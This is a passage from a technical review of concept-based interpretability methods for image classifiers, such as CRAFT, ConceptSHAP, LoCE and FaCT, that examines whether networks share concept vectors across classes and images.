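To locate a concept in a single image, CRAFT traces its coefficient back to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation cannot do this directly, because the coefficient is the solution of a small optimisation problem rather than the output of a layer. CRAFT instead uses implicit differentiation, which calculates how the solution would change with a small change in the activation, using the conditions that the solution must satisfy. Standard attribution methods can then draw one heat map per concept. When ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", CRAFT's maps marked the ground as "dirt" and the spacesuit's legs as "ski pants", both of which are common in pictures of people with shovels.

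Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new images. In the scores below, 1 means the same accuracy as people who trained without explanations.

| Task | Grad-CAM | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a bias (husky or wolf) | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Learn an unfamiliar strategy (leaves) | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
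| Understand failures (kit fox or red fox) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most in the first task, and part of its advantage came from the maps on single images. In the fox task, people did worse with either concept method than with no explanation. No attribution method beat that baseline either, so the task itself may be the problem. But a coherent set of concepts evidently doesn't guarantee that people will understand why a network fails.

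A further experiment tested the recursion by asking people to find the odd crop among five, all from the same class. Machine-learning experts were right 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts. Non-experts were right 61.1% and 67.0% of the time, and only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. Both groups also judged about three times in four that a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the parent concept. The accuracies are far below the 99% for ACE, but an odd crop from the same class is probably harder to spot, and the crops had more background than segments do.

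The number of concepts in a class depends on the layer where the recursion stops. A car concept that looks unified in the last layer may contain separate concepts for near and distant cars one layer down.

### Bringing the factorization closer to the prediction

ICE, a method from 2021, came between ACE and CRAFT. It factorizes the activation cubes of whole images, so it needs neither segments nor crops. Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems inconsistent with the description by Vielhaben and colleagues. They say ICE flattens the cubes and looks for directions in feature space, in which case the same direction could be active at any position.

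Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, allows a concept to be a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace rather than only a single direction. One concept can therefore include variation in how a wheel looks. MCD first tries to express each activation as a combination of a few others, assuming that activations in the same subspace can reconstruct one another. It then clusters the activations based on these combinations and uses PCA to find the main directions within each cluster.

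This extra freedom could help with the four hypothetical patches, because a plane can contain both candidate car-wheel vectors, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and we would not have to choose between them. But the same plane also contains the paint vector (0, 1, 0), so the car door would belong to the wheel concept too. Subspaces therefore reduce one ambiguity but risk merging concepts that single vectors keep separate.

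MCD's other contribution is an exact account of the class score. In the last layer before the answer, many networks compute the score as a weighted sum w · a, plus a constant. MCD splits the activation a into one part per concept and a remainder that no concept covers, so their contributions add up to w · a without any approximation. It also measures what share of the weight vector the concepts cover:

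η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w⊥ is the component of w perpendicular to every concept. Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until η reached 0.5 for each of ten ImageNet classes. For "police van", the concepts included windows and livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. They then masked concepts in order of relevance. With methods that forced concepts to be perpendicular, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was masked, and that concept often covered the whole object. Among the methods that found several relevant concepts, MCD lowered accuracy fastest.

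NMF has a different weakness. It minimises the error in the activations, but even a small error can change the classifier's answer if it lies in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *FACE*, using images that ResNet-34 always classified correctly. When they replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, the network recognised only 40% of the "train" images. An importance score computed from those reconstructions would partly describe a computation that the network doesn't perform on the real images.

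FACE adds a penalty for changed predictions to the usual objective:

minimise ½‖A − UW‖² + λ × KL(h(A) ‖ h(UW)) subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Here, h is the rest of the network, including the step that turns its scores into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the probabilities from the rebuilt activations differ from the original ones, and λ sets how heavily to penalise the difference. With this term, the network kept all its correct answers in every class that Bhusal and colleagues tested. The ranking of concepts also changed. For "rabbit", CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the body fur first.

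FACE scores perfectly on this test partly because it is trained for it. Many different dictionaries can also preserve the model's answer, since different ways of dividing up an activation can lead to the same probabilities. The penalty makes a class's concepts more relevant to its prediction, but it doesn't push two classes toward the same vectors.

### Linking the wheels of jeeps and cabs

Running ACE or CRAFT on jeeps and then on cabs may produce a group of wheels each time, but neither result links the two groups. A person who calls both groups "wheel" has compared the pictures, not the network's representations.

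Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool that links classes that share similar concepts. They ran ACE on 143 ImageNet classes in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, asked for ten concepts per class, and kept 1,211 concepts after filtering by influence. The tool clusters these concepts again, this time across classes, and draws a line between any two classes with concepts in the same cluster.

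Among seven kinds of vehicle, the tool linked jeeps to cabs through clusters of car sides and clusters of wheels. It also linked zebras to lionfish through stripes, and white wolves to Samoyed dogs through white fur. Such links can help readers notice plausible reuse that they would probably miss if they read 143 separate lists.

The links between classes are weaker as evidence of reuse, because the clustering treats similarity as all or nothing. Two concepts have a similarity of 1 if they fall in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The user can set the number of clusters, and by default the tool picks the number that separates the concepts best. Every class would share every concept if there were only one cluster, and no two classes would share any if there were 1,211. A link therefore means little unless we know the range of cluster counts over which it holds.

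There is also no natural place to draw the boundary. Suppose the wheel vectors of jeeps, cabs and bicycles lie in one plane, at 0, 35 and 70 degrees. The cab's wheel has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with each of the other two, but the jeep's and bicycle's wheels have a similarity of only 0.34. A clustering method must either put all three wheels together, even though the jeep's and bicycle's are far apart, or separate the cab's wheel from one of its close neighbours.

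Huang and colleagues asked ten people without deep-learning expertise to use the tool. Participants readily named what linked classes had in common, such as tyres and windows for police vans and ambulances. This shows that people can interpret the links, but it doesn't show whether the links are correct. Testing that would require pairs of concepts that the network is known to share or keep separate.

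A link also doesn't show whether a concept matters in both classes. City streets influenced the score of several vehicle classes but not that of "jeep". Huang and colleagues suggest this is because most of the jeep photographs had deserts or woods in the background. Finding a concept and scoring its influence are separate steps that can use different images.

### Found in a class, scored in an image

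CONE-SHAP, the method of Li and colleagues, finds concepts almost exactly as ACE does, with the same three levels of segmentation and K-means with 20 groups per class. Only the scoring differs, because CONE-SHAP first scores the segments of single images.

An exact Shapley value is impractical to compute for an image with 145 segments, because it requires going through about 2¹⁴⁵ combinations. CONE-SHAP instead samples five of a segment's neighbours, which either touch it or belong to the same concept, and goes through only their combinations, about 32. A concept's score in an image is the sum of its segments' values, and its score for the class is the average over all its segments in all images.

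CONE-SHAP found one set of concepts for the whole jeep class, and the most important overall were the body, windows, number plates and wheels. The explanations of two photographs used the same set, but the importance of each concept depended on the picture. The front window was most important in one, with a score of 0.49, while the body was most important in the other, where the window was out of sight.

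Li and colleagues masked the five most important concepts in images from 20 classes. Accuracy fell to 4.7% with CONE-SHAP's ranking and to 17.9% with ACE's. It fell to 8.4% with a much simpler baseline, which masks each segment alone and records the change in the class score. So most of the improvement over ACE seems to come from measuring the effect of masking directly, and less from CONE-SHAP's use of neighbours. The test also removes segments by masking them, which favours any score calculated by masking.

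The class average is taken over the segments that belong to a concept rather than all the images in the class, so a concept that occurs in three photographs can rank as high as one that occurs in fifty. A reader who sees only the class scores cannot tell a rare but decisive feature from a common one.

"Class-based" can therefore describe either where a method looks for concepts or what its importance scores refer to. The methods combine the two in different ways:

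| Method | Where it looks for concepts | What its scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Images of one class | The class |
| CRAFT | Images predicted as one class | The class, with maps for single images |
| CONE-SHAP | Images of one class | Each image, then the class |
| MCD | One class or the whole training set | Each image and each class |
| ConceptSHAP | All classes together | All classes together, then each class |

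A heat map on one image can show a concept that the method learned from hundreds of others. The middle column matters more for the question of reuse, because only a search that covers several classes can return a single vector for all of them.

### One dictionary for all classes

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) search for concepts across all classes at once in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. With ACE and TCAV, ten concepts can all have high importance scores and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh and colleagues therefore ask how well the network could perform if it received only the concepts.

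To measure this, they take each patch of an image and calculate the inner product of its activation with every concept vector, after scaling both to length 1. They set values below a threshold to zero. A small extra network g turns these concept scores back into activations, and the original network's remaining layers make a prediction from them. The completeness score of a set of concepts is

η = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

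where "accuracy from concepts" is the best that any g can achieve. Suppose a network distinguishes 50 animals with 90% accuracy, chance is 2%, and the concepts alone allow 68%. Completeness is then 66/88, or 0.75. A set that carries no useful information scores 0, and a set that preserves the full accuracy scores 1.

Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, and judging concepts one at a time can be misleading. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs whether an odd number of features is present. Someone who knows whether each feature but one is present can only guess the answer, so completeness is 0. Adding the missing feature raises completeness to 1, although that feature alone would also have a completeness of 0.

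High completeness shows that the concepts carry enough information to recover the answers, but not that the network divides up that information the way the concepts do, or reuses any of it across classes. For example, a dictionary with one vector for each animal, such as "anything that looks like a rabbit", could have a completeness near 1 even if no concept is active in two classes.

For discovery, Yeh and colleagues adjust the concept vectors and g together to

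maximise log P(correct label | concept scores) + R

The first term rewards completeness. The second is meant to make the concepts readable:

R = λ₁ × (mean similarity of each concept to its K nearest patches) − λ₂ × (mean similarity between different concepts)

The objective pulls each vector towards a tight group of patches and pushes the vectors away from one another. This repulsion favours reuse because it penalises separate vectors for jeep wheels and cab wheels if those vectors are similar. Some of the sharing in the result may therefore come from the objective.

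Yeh and colleagues first tried the method on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Twenty people looked at the patches nearest to each discovered vector and named the shape. They recovered all five relevant shapes with the new method, about 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with K-means and three with a version of ACE. This is good evidence that the method can find the right parts when the labels depend on distinct, known parts, but the same check isn't possible for photographs of animals, where the right parts aren't known in advance.

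### Which animals share a head?

ConceptSHAP, the method's importance score, divides completeness among the concepts. It is a Shapley value like those for the train and the track, but it is computed from completeness instead of the class probability, so the scores of all concepts add up to the total completeness.

Yeh and colleagues score each concept for each class by measuring accuracy only on images of that class, with the same concepts and the same g. A concept's overall score is the average of its class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class. With 50 classes of equal size, a concept that contributes 0.02 to every class has the same overall score as one that contributes 1 to a single class and nothing to the others. Only the class scores distinguish a widely reused concept from a class detector.

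Yeh and colleagues applied this to Inception-V3 on Animals with Attributes, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The network classified 90% of test images correctly. They fitted 70 concept vectors to all the animals at once, then removed one of any two whose inner product was above 0.95, which left 53.

Several of these were important for more than one animal. One responded to oval heads with large, round, black eyes, and it contributed to "rabbit", "squirrel" and "weasel". Another responded to grass and contributed to "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bobcat". A third responded to more rectangular heads and was important for "bobcat", "lion", "leopard", "tiger", "antelope" and "gorilla".

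A single vector was close to patches from several animals and helped to recover the correct label for each. This is more direct evidence of reuse than links drawn between concepts afterwards, because nobody had to decide whether the rabbit's head and the squirrel's head were similar enough to merge.

Yeh and colleagues present only selected examples, so we don't know how many of the 53 concepts are shared by several classes. The class scores also depend on g, which was trained to make predictions from the concepts as accurate as possible. If the rabbit score depends on the oval head, the head vector carries information that identifies rabbits, but the original network may rely on other information in the same activation.

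A concept can contribute more to completeness than another concept but change the output less. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The concept with the most direct insults had a lower ConceptSHAP score (0.280) than a concept of milder complaints (0.306). However, appending typical phrases from the insult concept to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases from the milder concept lowered it only to 0.364. They suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the insult concept misses. A concept's importance therefore depends on the other concepts in the set as well as on its own effect.

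### Fine detail or visible reuse

A joint dictionary of 53 concepts for 50 animals has little room for detail. If ACE assigned ten concepts to each animal, it would have 500. Many would presumably be repeats of heads, grass and fur, but some could be a bobcat's ear tufts or the stripes on a tiger's face. The joint dictionary describes the heads of a bobcat, an antelope and a gorilla with one vector. The network may reuse one pattern for all three, or the method may have merged three patterns because it had too few vectors to keep them separate.

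The 17 near-duplicates are some evidence against the second explanation, that the dictionary had too few vectors. It had spare vectors, yet rabbits, squirrels and weasels still shared a head concept. However, the optimisation may have moved several vectors to the same place and left them there, in which case the spare vectors were never available for finer distinctions. Fitting dictionaries of several sizes would help to decide. If the shared head concept remains as the number of vectors grows from 70 to 700, a shortage of vectors is an unlikely cause.

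The number of concepts also depends on the similarity cut-off for merging duplicates. Yeh and colleagues use 0.95, so they merge only vectors that are almost identical. The two wheel vectors in the four-patch example had a similarity of 0.8 and would have remained separate concepts. A joint dictionary can therefore contain duplicates too, though usually fewer than a collection of class dictionaries.

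A joint fit is more likely to miss a rare feature because the feature makes up a smaller share of the data, just as pooling car photographs can lose the steering wheel. A chest patch that covers two of the 49 positions in every photograph of one animal makes up about 4% of the rows in that animal's table, but only 0.08% of the rows in a table shared by 50 equally common animals.

Yeh and colleagues' objective can still reward a rare feature that helps to identify an animal. But its readability term compares each concept with its K nearest patches, where K is half the average class size, or about 270 for the animal photographs. If a feature occurs in only 50 patches, the rest of those 270 resemble it less, which lowers its score.

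Class-based methods avoid part of this problem because other classes cannot crowd out a feature, but they repeat concepts across classes. Huang and colleagues note that the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of classes, whereas a joint dictionary can grow more slowly if classes share parts.

Some methods, including MCD, accept images from either one class or the whole training set. A researcher could run MCD both ways on the same network and compare the resulting concepts, since only the input images would differ. If a subspace found using all classes lies close to one found using only jeeps and another found using only cabs, the similarity is less likely to be a by-product of pooling the classes. Vielhaben and colleagues describe a distance between subspaces that could measure how close they are.

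One can check a merged concept with CRAFT's recursion, which works on any set of crops that contain a concept. For example, one could apply it to the head concept that bobcats, antelopes and gorillas share. If an earlier layer splits the crops neatly by animal, the joint vector covers several patterns that the network still distinguished at that layer. If the sub-concepts are eyes, ears and muzzles, each with crops from several animals, the network also reuses concepts for the parts of the head.

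## Do vectors found in single images agree on one concept?

A joint dictionary may use one head vector for a bobcat, an antelope and a gorilla, whether or not the network represents those heads differently. Fitting a separate vector in each image means the images don't have to share one. If a network has one concept of a car, vectors fitted independently in a thousand street photographs should point in roughly the same direction, and if it has several, the vectors should fall into groups.

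To compare vectors from different images, we need to know that they all stand for the same thing. The simplest solution is to let people define the concept. For example, someone outlines the cars in every photograph, and the method finds the direction that picks out the outlined cars. This can't discover concepts nobody thought of, but it avoids having to match concepts between images.

### One vector for the whole dataset

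Two well-known methods give each human-named concept a single vector. One of them, TCAV, whose score ACE also uses, takes its vector from a classifier that learns which images contain the concept but not where it appears in them.

Net2Vec also uses location. It needs a mask for each image, which is 1 on the pixels that show the concept and 0 elsewhere. It gives each channel k of a layer a weight vₖ and adds up the channels' activation maps Aₖ:

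map = v₁A₁ + v₂A₂ + … + v_d A_d

It then enlarges this map to the size of the mask and converts each value to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Locations with values above 0.5 count as part of the concept. Net2Vec learns the weights that best reproduce the masks of all the images together, so its vector has to separate any car from any background in the dataset.

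Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN*, question whether one vector can properly represent a concept. A network might represent nearby and distant cars so differently that a single vector would be a compromise between two sub-concepts. Two human concepts, such as "car" and "truck", might also overlap so much that no vector separates them.

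Mikriukov and colleagues argue that running Net2Vec on many small random samples would not reveal the smaller sub-concepts, because even 50 to 100 images are enough to average them out. They support this with a calculation rather than an experiment. If 10 of 100 car photographs show a particular sub-concept, the chance that a random sample of ten contains at least seven of them is less than one in a million. Random samples will therefore almost never isolate such a sub-concept. But a vector fitted to a mixed sample may still work on the rare images if they share enough features with the common ones.

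### One vector for each image

The alternative is to use a sample of one image, which gives a local concept embedding (LoCE). A LoCE has one weight per channel, like a Net2Vec vector. Unlike DCNE's clusters, it doesn't depend on attribution maps for single neurons.

For an image with N pixels, let cᵢ be the mask at pixel i and sᵢ the value of the enlarged map after the sigmoid. LoCE chooses the weights v that

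minimise −(1/N) Σᵢ [α cᵢ sᵢ + (1 − α)(1 − cᵢ)(1 − sᵢ)]

where α is the share of the image outside the mask. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake, because without it the best solution would be the worst mask.) The first term rewards high values inside the mask and the second rewards low values outside it. If a car covers 10% of the picture, α is 0.9, so each car pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel. The car and the background then have equal weight in total, and the fit can't succeed by calling everything background.

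Net2Vec uses the same loss but sums it over all images. For LoCE, Mikriukov and colleagues start all weights at zero, resize maps and masks to 100 by 100 pixels, and run 50 rounds of optimisation. Repeating this for every image produces a set of vectors for each concept.

They look for groups in the cloud in two ways. The first is hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the spread within clusters. This produces a tree that one can cut at any height to get more or fewer clusters. Second, they reduce the vectors to two dimensions with a method called UMAP and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the cloud as a sum of bell-shaped blobs. They choose the number of blobs using a statistical criterion that weighs how well the mixture fits against how many parameters it has.

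The experiments covered six networks. Four were image classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN) and two were object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR), which also locate each object. Half of the six were convolutional. The other three use transformers, in which distant parts of an image can influence each other directly. The photographs came from three datasets:

| Dataset | Concepts | Image masks |
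|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals | 3,212 |
| PASCAL VOC | 20 kinds of people, vehicles, animals and objects | 2,147 |
| Capybara Dataset | Capybaras, which the networks had not seen in training | 165 |

If a photograph shows several cars, one mask covers all of them, so even a single LoCE can average over a near car and a distant one.

### Near cars, distant cars and trucks

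For "car", the clusters in both detectors corresponded to nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had no cluster for distant cars. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that this cluster is missing because the classifiers trained on ImageNet, where a single object usually fills much of the picture, and because their late layers have too few positions to represent small objects. The vectors for "person" grouped by distance, pose, clothing and activity, including small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing.

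The number of sub-concepts is harder to determine. Mikriukov and colleagues found the three groups of cars by setting the height of the cut by hand, and a tree can be cut into three groups whether or not there are gaps between the vectors. They also applied an automatic rule to the vectors of all concepts mixed together. Starting at the top of the tree, the rule accepts a cluster if more than 80% of its vectors come from one concept and otherwise splits it, until the resulting clusters contain less than about 5% of all vectors.

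On MS COCO, this rule gave between 17 and 21 clusters in every network and layer. The share of vectors that belonged to their cluster's main concept varied much more, from 22% in DETR's last tested layer to 61% in SWIN's. The number of clusters probably reflects the 5% limit, since we would expect the number of sub-concepts to vary more. We therefore can't use the cluster count to judge how finely a network divides its concepts.

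The vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped in all six networks, as did those for buses and trains, and those for cats and dogs. Mikriukov and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the smallest distance between a vector of one concept and a vector of another by the average distance within the first concept, so a lower ratio means more overlap. In DETR's second encoder layer, the ratio was 0.14 for cars and 0.11 for both buses and trucks, compared with 0.73 for zebras.

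Since the measure depends on the closest pair, one odd image can make two concepts look poorly separated. MS COCO contained such images, with some regions labeled both "car" and "truck". Two identical masks on the same image must give the same vector when the fit starts from the same place, however well the network separates cars from trucks. A more informative cause was the breadth of the "truck" label, which covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries. These look very different from one another, and a few trucks appeared in clusters that otherwise separated cars from buses.

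The clouds also had outliers, vectors with a large total distance to the other vectors of their concept. One came from a capybara whose mask covered only its outline. Others came from close-ups, such as a photograph of only a person's hand, or from confusing scenes, such as a cat and a dog on the same sofa. Some of these outliers reflect the mask more than the network. Mikriukov and colleagues leave open whether the network also makes mistakes on the images that produced outliers.

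### How one cat can give two vectors

The groups could mean that the network has several sub-concepts, but they could also come from differences in the objects' surroundings. A LoCE is fitted to separate an object from its surroundings, so it can change when only the surroundings change.

A hypothetical layer has four channels that respond to fur, whiskers, fabric and snouts. The same cat lies on a sofa in one image and beside a dog in another, and its activation is (3, 1, 0, 0) in both. The sofa's activation is (1, 0, 3, 0) and the dog's is (3, 0, 0, 2). When a fit starts from zero, the loss first moves the vector towards the average activation inside the mask minus the average outside it. That difference is (2, 1, −3, 0) for the sofa image and (0, 1, 0, −2) for the dog image.

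| | Score with the sofa image's vector | Score with the dog image's vector | Score with their average | Score with (0, 1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sofa | −7 | 0 | −3.5 | −3 |
| Dog | 6 | −4 | 1 | −2 |

One image shows a cat with a sofa, and the other shows a cat with a dog. For each image's vector, a positive score means "cat". Each vector picks out the cat in its own image, but their cosine similarity is only 0.12, because fur helps to distinguish the cat from the sofa but not from the dog. Someone who saw only the two vectors might conclude that the network has two cat concepts, although it represents the cat identically in both images.

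Real LoCEs depend on the background too. Mikriukov and colleagues searched for the images whose vectors were most similar to that of a given image. Searching with a cat beside a monitor returned other cats beside monitors, and searching with a person with a surfboard returned other water sports. They consider this useful for finding similar scenes. But it also means the clusters for tennis and surfing could come from courts and waves rather than different concepts of a person.

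Size could have a similar effect. A distant car covers only a few positions in a deep layer, and each of those positions probably also contains some road. Its vector might differ from a nearby car's because the activations inside the mask mix car and road. The clusters are also consistent with the network using different features for distant cars, whose door handles it can't detect.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested how three other factors affect the fit, using 950 images from MS COCO:

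- **Starting point.** In DETR's second encoder layer, the fit failed completely for 0.6% of images when all weights started at zero and for 31.9% when they started at one.
- **Resolution.** In the same layer, 3.5% of fits failed at 50 by 50 pixels, compared with 0.6% at 100 by 100. At the lower resolution, the masks of some small objects shrink to nothing.
- **Noise in the picture.** They added noise, fitted the vector again and calculated its correlation with the original. With random noise of 1% of the maximum brightness, the correlation in DETR's second encoder layer was 0.97, and with 10% it was 0.62. Turning one pixel in a thousand black or white lowered it to 0.74, and one in a hundred to 0.40. ViT was more stable, with a correlation of 0.82 in its last tested layer for one pixel in a hundred.

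Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that LoCEs are robust to noise. That seems too strong for DETR, where the car groups appeared, because a few stray pixels noticeably change the vector even though the car and the background stay the same. The noise also changes the network's activations, so we don't know how much of the change in the vector comes from the fit. They don't report the typical correlation between vectors from different photographs of cars. If it were also about 0.7, much of the spread could be noise.

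The test of starting points also doesn't show whether the vectors are similar, because it only measured the masks. In MobileNetV3's last tested layer, four ways of choosing the starting weights led to almost equally accurate masks, but different vectors can produce the same mask. In the last cube of ResNet-50, for example, an image has 49 positions and the vector has 2,048 weights, so infinitely many vectors produce exactly the same map. This counts against Mikriukov and colleagues' argument that a linear model is too simple to overfit a single image.

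None of these tests varies only the background or only the size of the object. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest pasting the same object onto many random backgrounds and fitting one vector to all the resulting pictures, but leave this to future work. One could also paste the same car at several sizes. If near and distant cars still formed separate groups after averaging over backgrounds, the evidence for sub-concepts would be much stronger.

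### Different vectors can still have a common solution

The last column of the cat example shows that one vector can separate the cat from both the sofa and the dog, even though the two local vectors are nearly perpendicular. Their average fails because it also classifies the dog as a cat. So neither a wide spread nor a poor average proves that a concept needs several vectors. To find out whether it does, one has to check how well the best common vector works.

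Mikriukov and colleagues provide the numbers for this, although they use them mainly to show that LoCEs are competitive. The table gives the overlap between predicted and human masks (intersection over union) on MS COCO, in the layers they used to compare concepts:

| Network | LoCE on its own image | Best cluster average | Average of all LoCEs | Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
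| DETR | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The first two columns have an advantage, because each LoCE is tested on the image it was fitted to and the second column uses whichever cluster fits best. Even so, in EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, Net2Vec's single vector scored within 0.01 of the vectors fitted to each image. In ViT and SWIN it also clearly beat the best cluster average. SWIN is the most striking case. The average of all its LoCEs scored only 0.20 while Net2Vec scored 0.54, so a good common vector existed even though the local vectors disagreed.

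For animals, Net2Vec did better than the LoCEs in these three networks, scoring 0.64 against 0.58 in EfficientNet. A vector fitted to one image should normally do at least as well on that image as a vector fitted to all of them. Some of the LoCEs must therefore have stopped short of the best solution, which adds to their spread. The loss isn't quite the same as the overlap score, which may explain part of the difference. In ViT's last tested layer, about a tenth of the fits failed completely.

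In each network, Net2Vec's score was furthest below the LoCEs' in the earliest layer. In DETR, the gap was 0.30 in the earliest of three layers, 0.12 in the middle one and 0.05 in the last. This fits the idea that a network first represents variants of an object separately and merges them later. But earlier layers often have more positions, which could also make it easier for a LoCE to fit details of one image.

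A single channel was a poor substitute for a vector. The best channel for each concept scored at most 0.25 in the layers listed in the table, and a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 channels scored between 0.23 and 0.37. So a concept can be spread over many channels and still have one useful direction.

### Do images of one class use the same concepts?

Even if "wheel" has a good common vector, the network may use it in only some of the car photographs. One can measure this by comparing the concepts that are active in two images of the same class.

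*A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) did this for self-explaining networks, which learn their concepts during training. The methods so far examine a network that is already trained. In the design from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), one part of the network calculates how strongly each concept is present and another calculates how relevant each concept is to the answer. The network multiplies the two values and combines the results into a prediction. Nobody labels the concepts, so people have to infer their meaning from examples. In a network that read handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens, and supported the predictions for two different inputs.

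Sinha and colleagues call their measure concept fidelity. For two images of the same class, with concept sets C₁ and C₂, it is

fidelity = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

that is, the number of concepts in both images divided by the number in either. If one car photograph has concepts 1, 4 and 7 and another has 1, 4 and 9, they share two of four, so the score is 0.5. Despite the name, this is a measure of consistency. It doesn't test whether an explanation matches what the network computes.

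With the standard self-explaining design, average fidelity was 0.61 to 0.81 for digits but only 0.21 to 0.31 for two collections of everyday objects, such as clocks and staplers. If two images of staplers have equally many concepts, a score of 0.30 means that they share slightly less than half of them.

Sinha and colleagues then trained networks to give images of the same class similar concepts. This roughly doubled the fidelity on everyday objects, to between 0.47 and 0.71, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded it. Accuracy changed much less, differing from the standard design's by less than two percentage points in nine of twelve tests on one of the collections. A network can evidently recognise a class about equally well whether or not it uses consistent concepts for it.

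The low scores call for some caution because Sinha and colleagues don't say how strong a concept has to be to count as present, and a different threshold could change every score. They also give no scores for pairs of images from different classes. If a stapler and a clock also had a fidelity of 0.30, the concepts would be almost useless for identifying the class, but if they scored 0.02, 0.30 would look fairly high. The networks also trained on many images in one style, such as photographs, and a few in another, such as clip art, and the scores are for the second style. Ordinary classifiers tested on ordinary photographs might be more consistent.

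The evidence also applies only to self-explaining networks. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) consider networks generally less reliable when they learn concepts without labels, because nobody controls what the concepts become. A classifier such as ResNet-50 has no explicit list of concepts, so we would first need a dictionary of them, and the fidelity would also depend on that dictionary.

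### When one vector is a fair summary

One vector represents a concept well if it works about as well for each recognisable group of images as a vector fitted to that group alone. By this standard, one vector per concept seems adequate in the late layers of EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, at least for locating people, vehicles and animals. Accounting for any differences among the LoCEs in those layers brought little or no improvement.

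The evidence for a single concept is weaker in the detectors, especially for vehicles. In DETR's second encoder layer, using the best cluster average for each image instead of the Net2Vec vector raised the overlap from 0.47 to 0.55 for vehicles, but only from 0.65 to 0.68 for animals and from 0.63 to 0.65 for people. In YOLOv5, the overlap also rose most for vehicles. Picking the best of several clusters would raise the overlap somewhat even if the clusters were arbitrary, but that doesn't explain why it rose more for vehicles. Vehicles are where a single vector most plausibly averages over distinct things, such as near and distant cars, so several vectors, a region or a mixture might describe the concept better.

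An average over all images can hide the problem. Suppose distant cars make up 5% of the car images and one vector locates them with an overlap of 0.6. A second vector that misses them completely but does equally well on the rest would have an average only 0.03 lower. That difference might be acceptable to someone checking whether a picture contains a car, but finding out why a driving system overlooks distant cars would require separate scores for each distance.

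## How many concepts are shared between classes, and does the layer matter?

The joint dictionary that used one vector for the heads of rabbits, squirrels and weasels had only 53 concepts for 50 animals, and the examples shown were selected. To estimate how many concepts a network shares between classes, we need a dictionary with room for thousands of class-specific concepts and a measure of how many classes use each one. We also need to check that each shared concept represents similar things in all the classes that use it.

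*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing all of this. FaCT, short for Faithful Concept Traces, is an image classifier with a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### A classifier that computes its answer from concepts

ACE and CRAFT attach a dictionary of concepts to a trained network and then estimate how much each concept mattered. FaCT puts the dictionary inside the network. At a chosen layer, a sparse autoencoder uses the dictionary to reconstruct the activation at each position. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so class scores can't depend on anything the reconstruction leaves out.

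The later layers must also allow an exact division of the score among concepts. Ordinary layers add constants, called biases, that belong to no input. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have none. A B-cos unit with a weight vector w of length 1 and an input x computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where cos(w, x) is their cosine similarity and B sets how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as w. For any particular input the cosine is just a number, so we can multiply it into the weights and write the output as an ordinary weighted sum of the input values. A stack of such layers is a weighted sum too. The autoencoder fits in because it has no biases either, and setting negative values to zero amounts to multiplying each value by 1 or 0. Each class score is therefore

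score = contribution of concept 1 + … + contribution of concept K

with nothing left over. The same calculation divides a concept's activation exactly among the pixels, or among the concepts of an earlier layer. In a picture of a school bus, an early "yellow" concept supplied 4.3% of the class score, and an early "curve" concept supplied 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

We can't tell from an exact sum how the output would change if we removed a concept. Suppose a unit has B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The second input value has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing, but removing it changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

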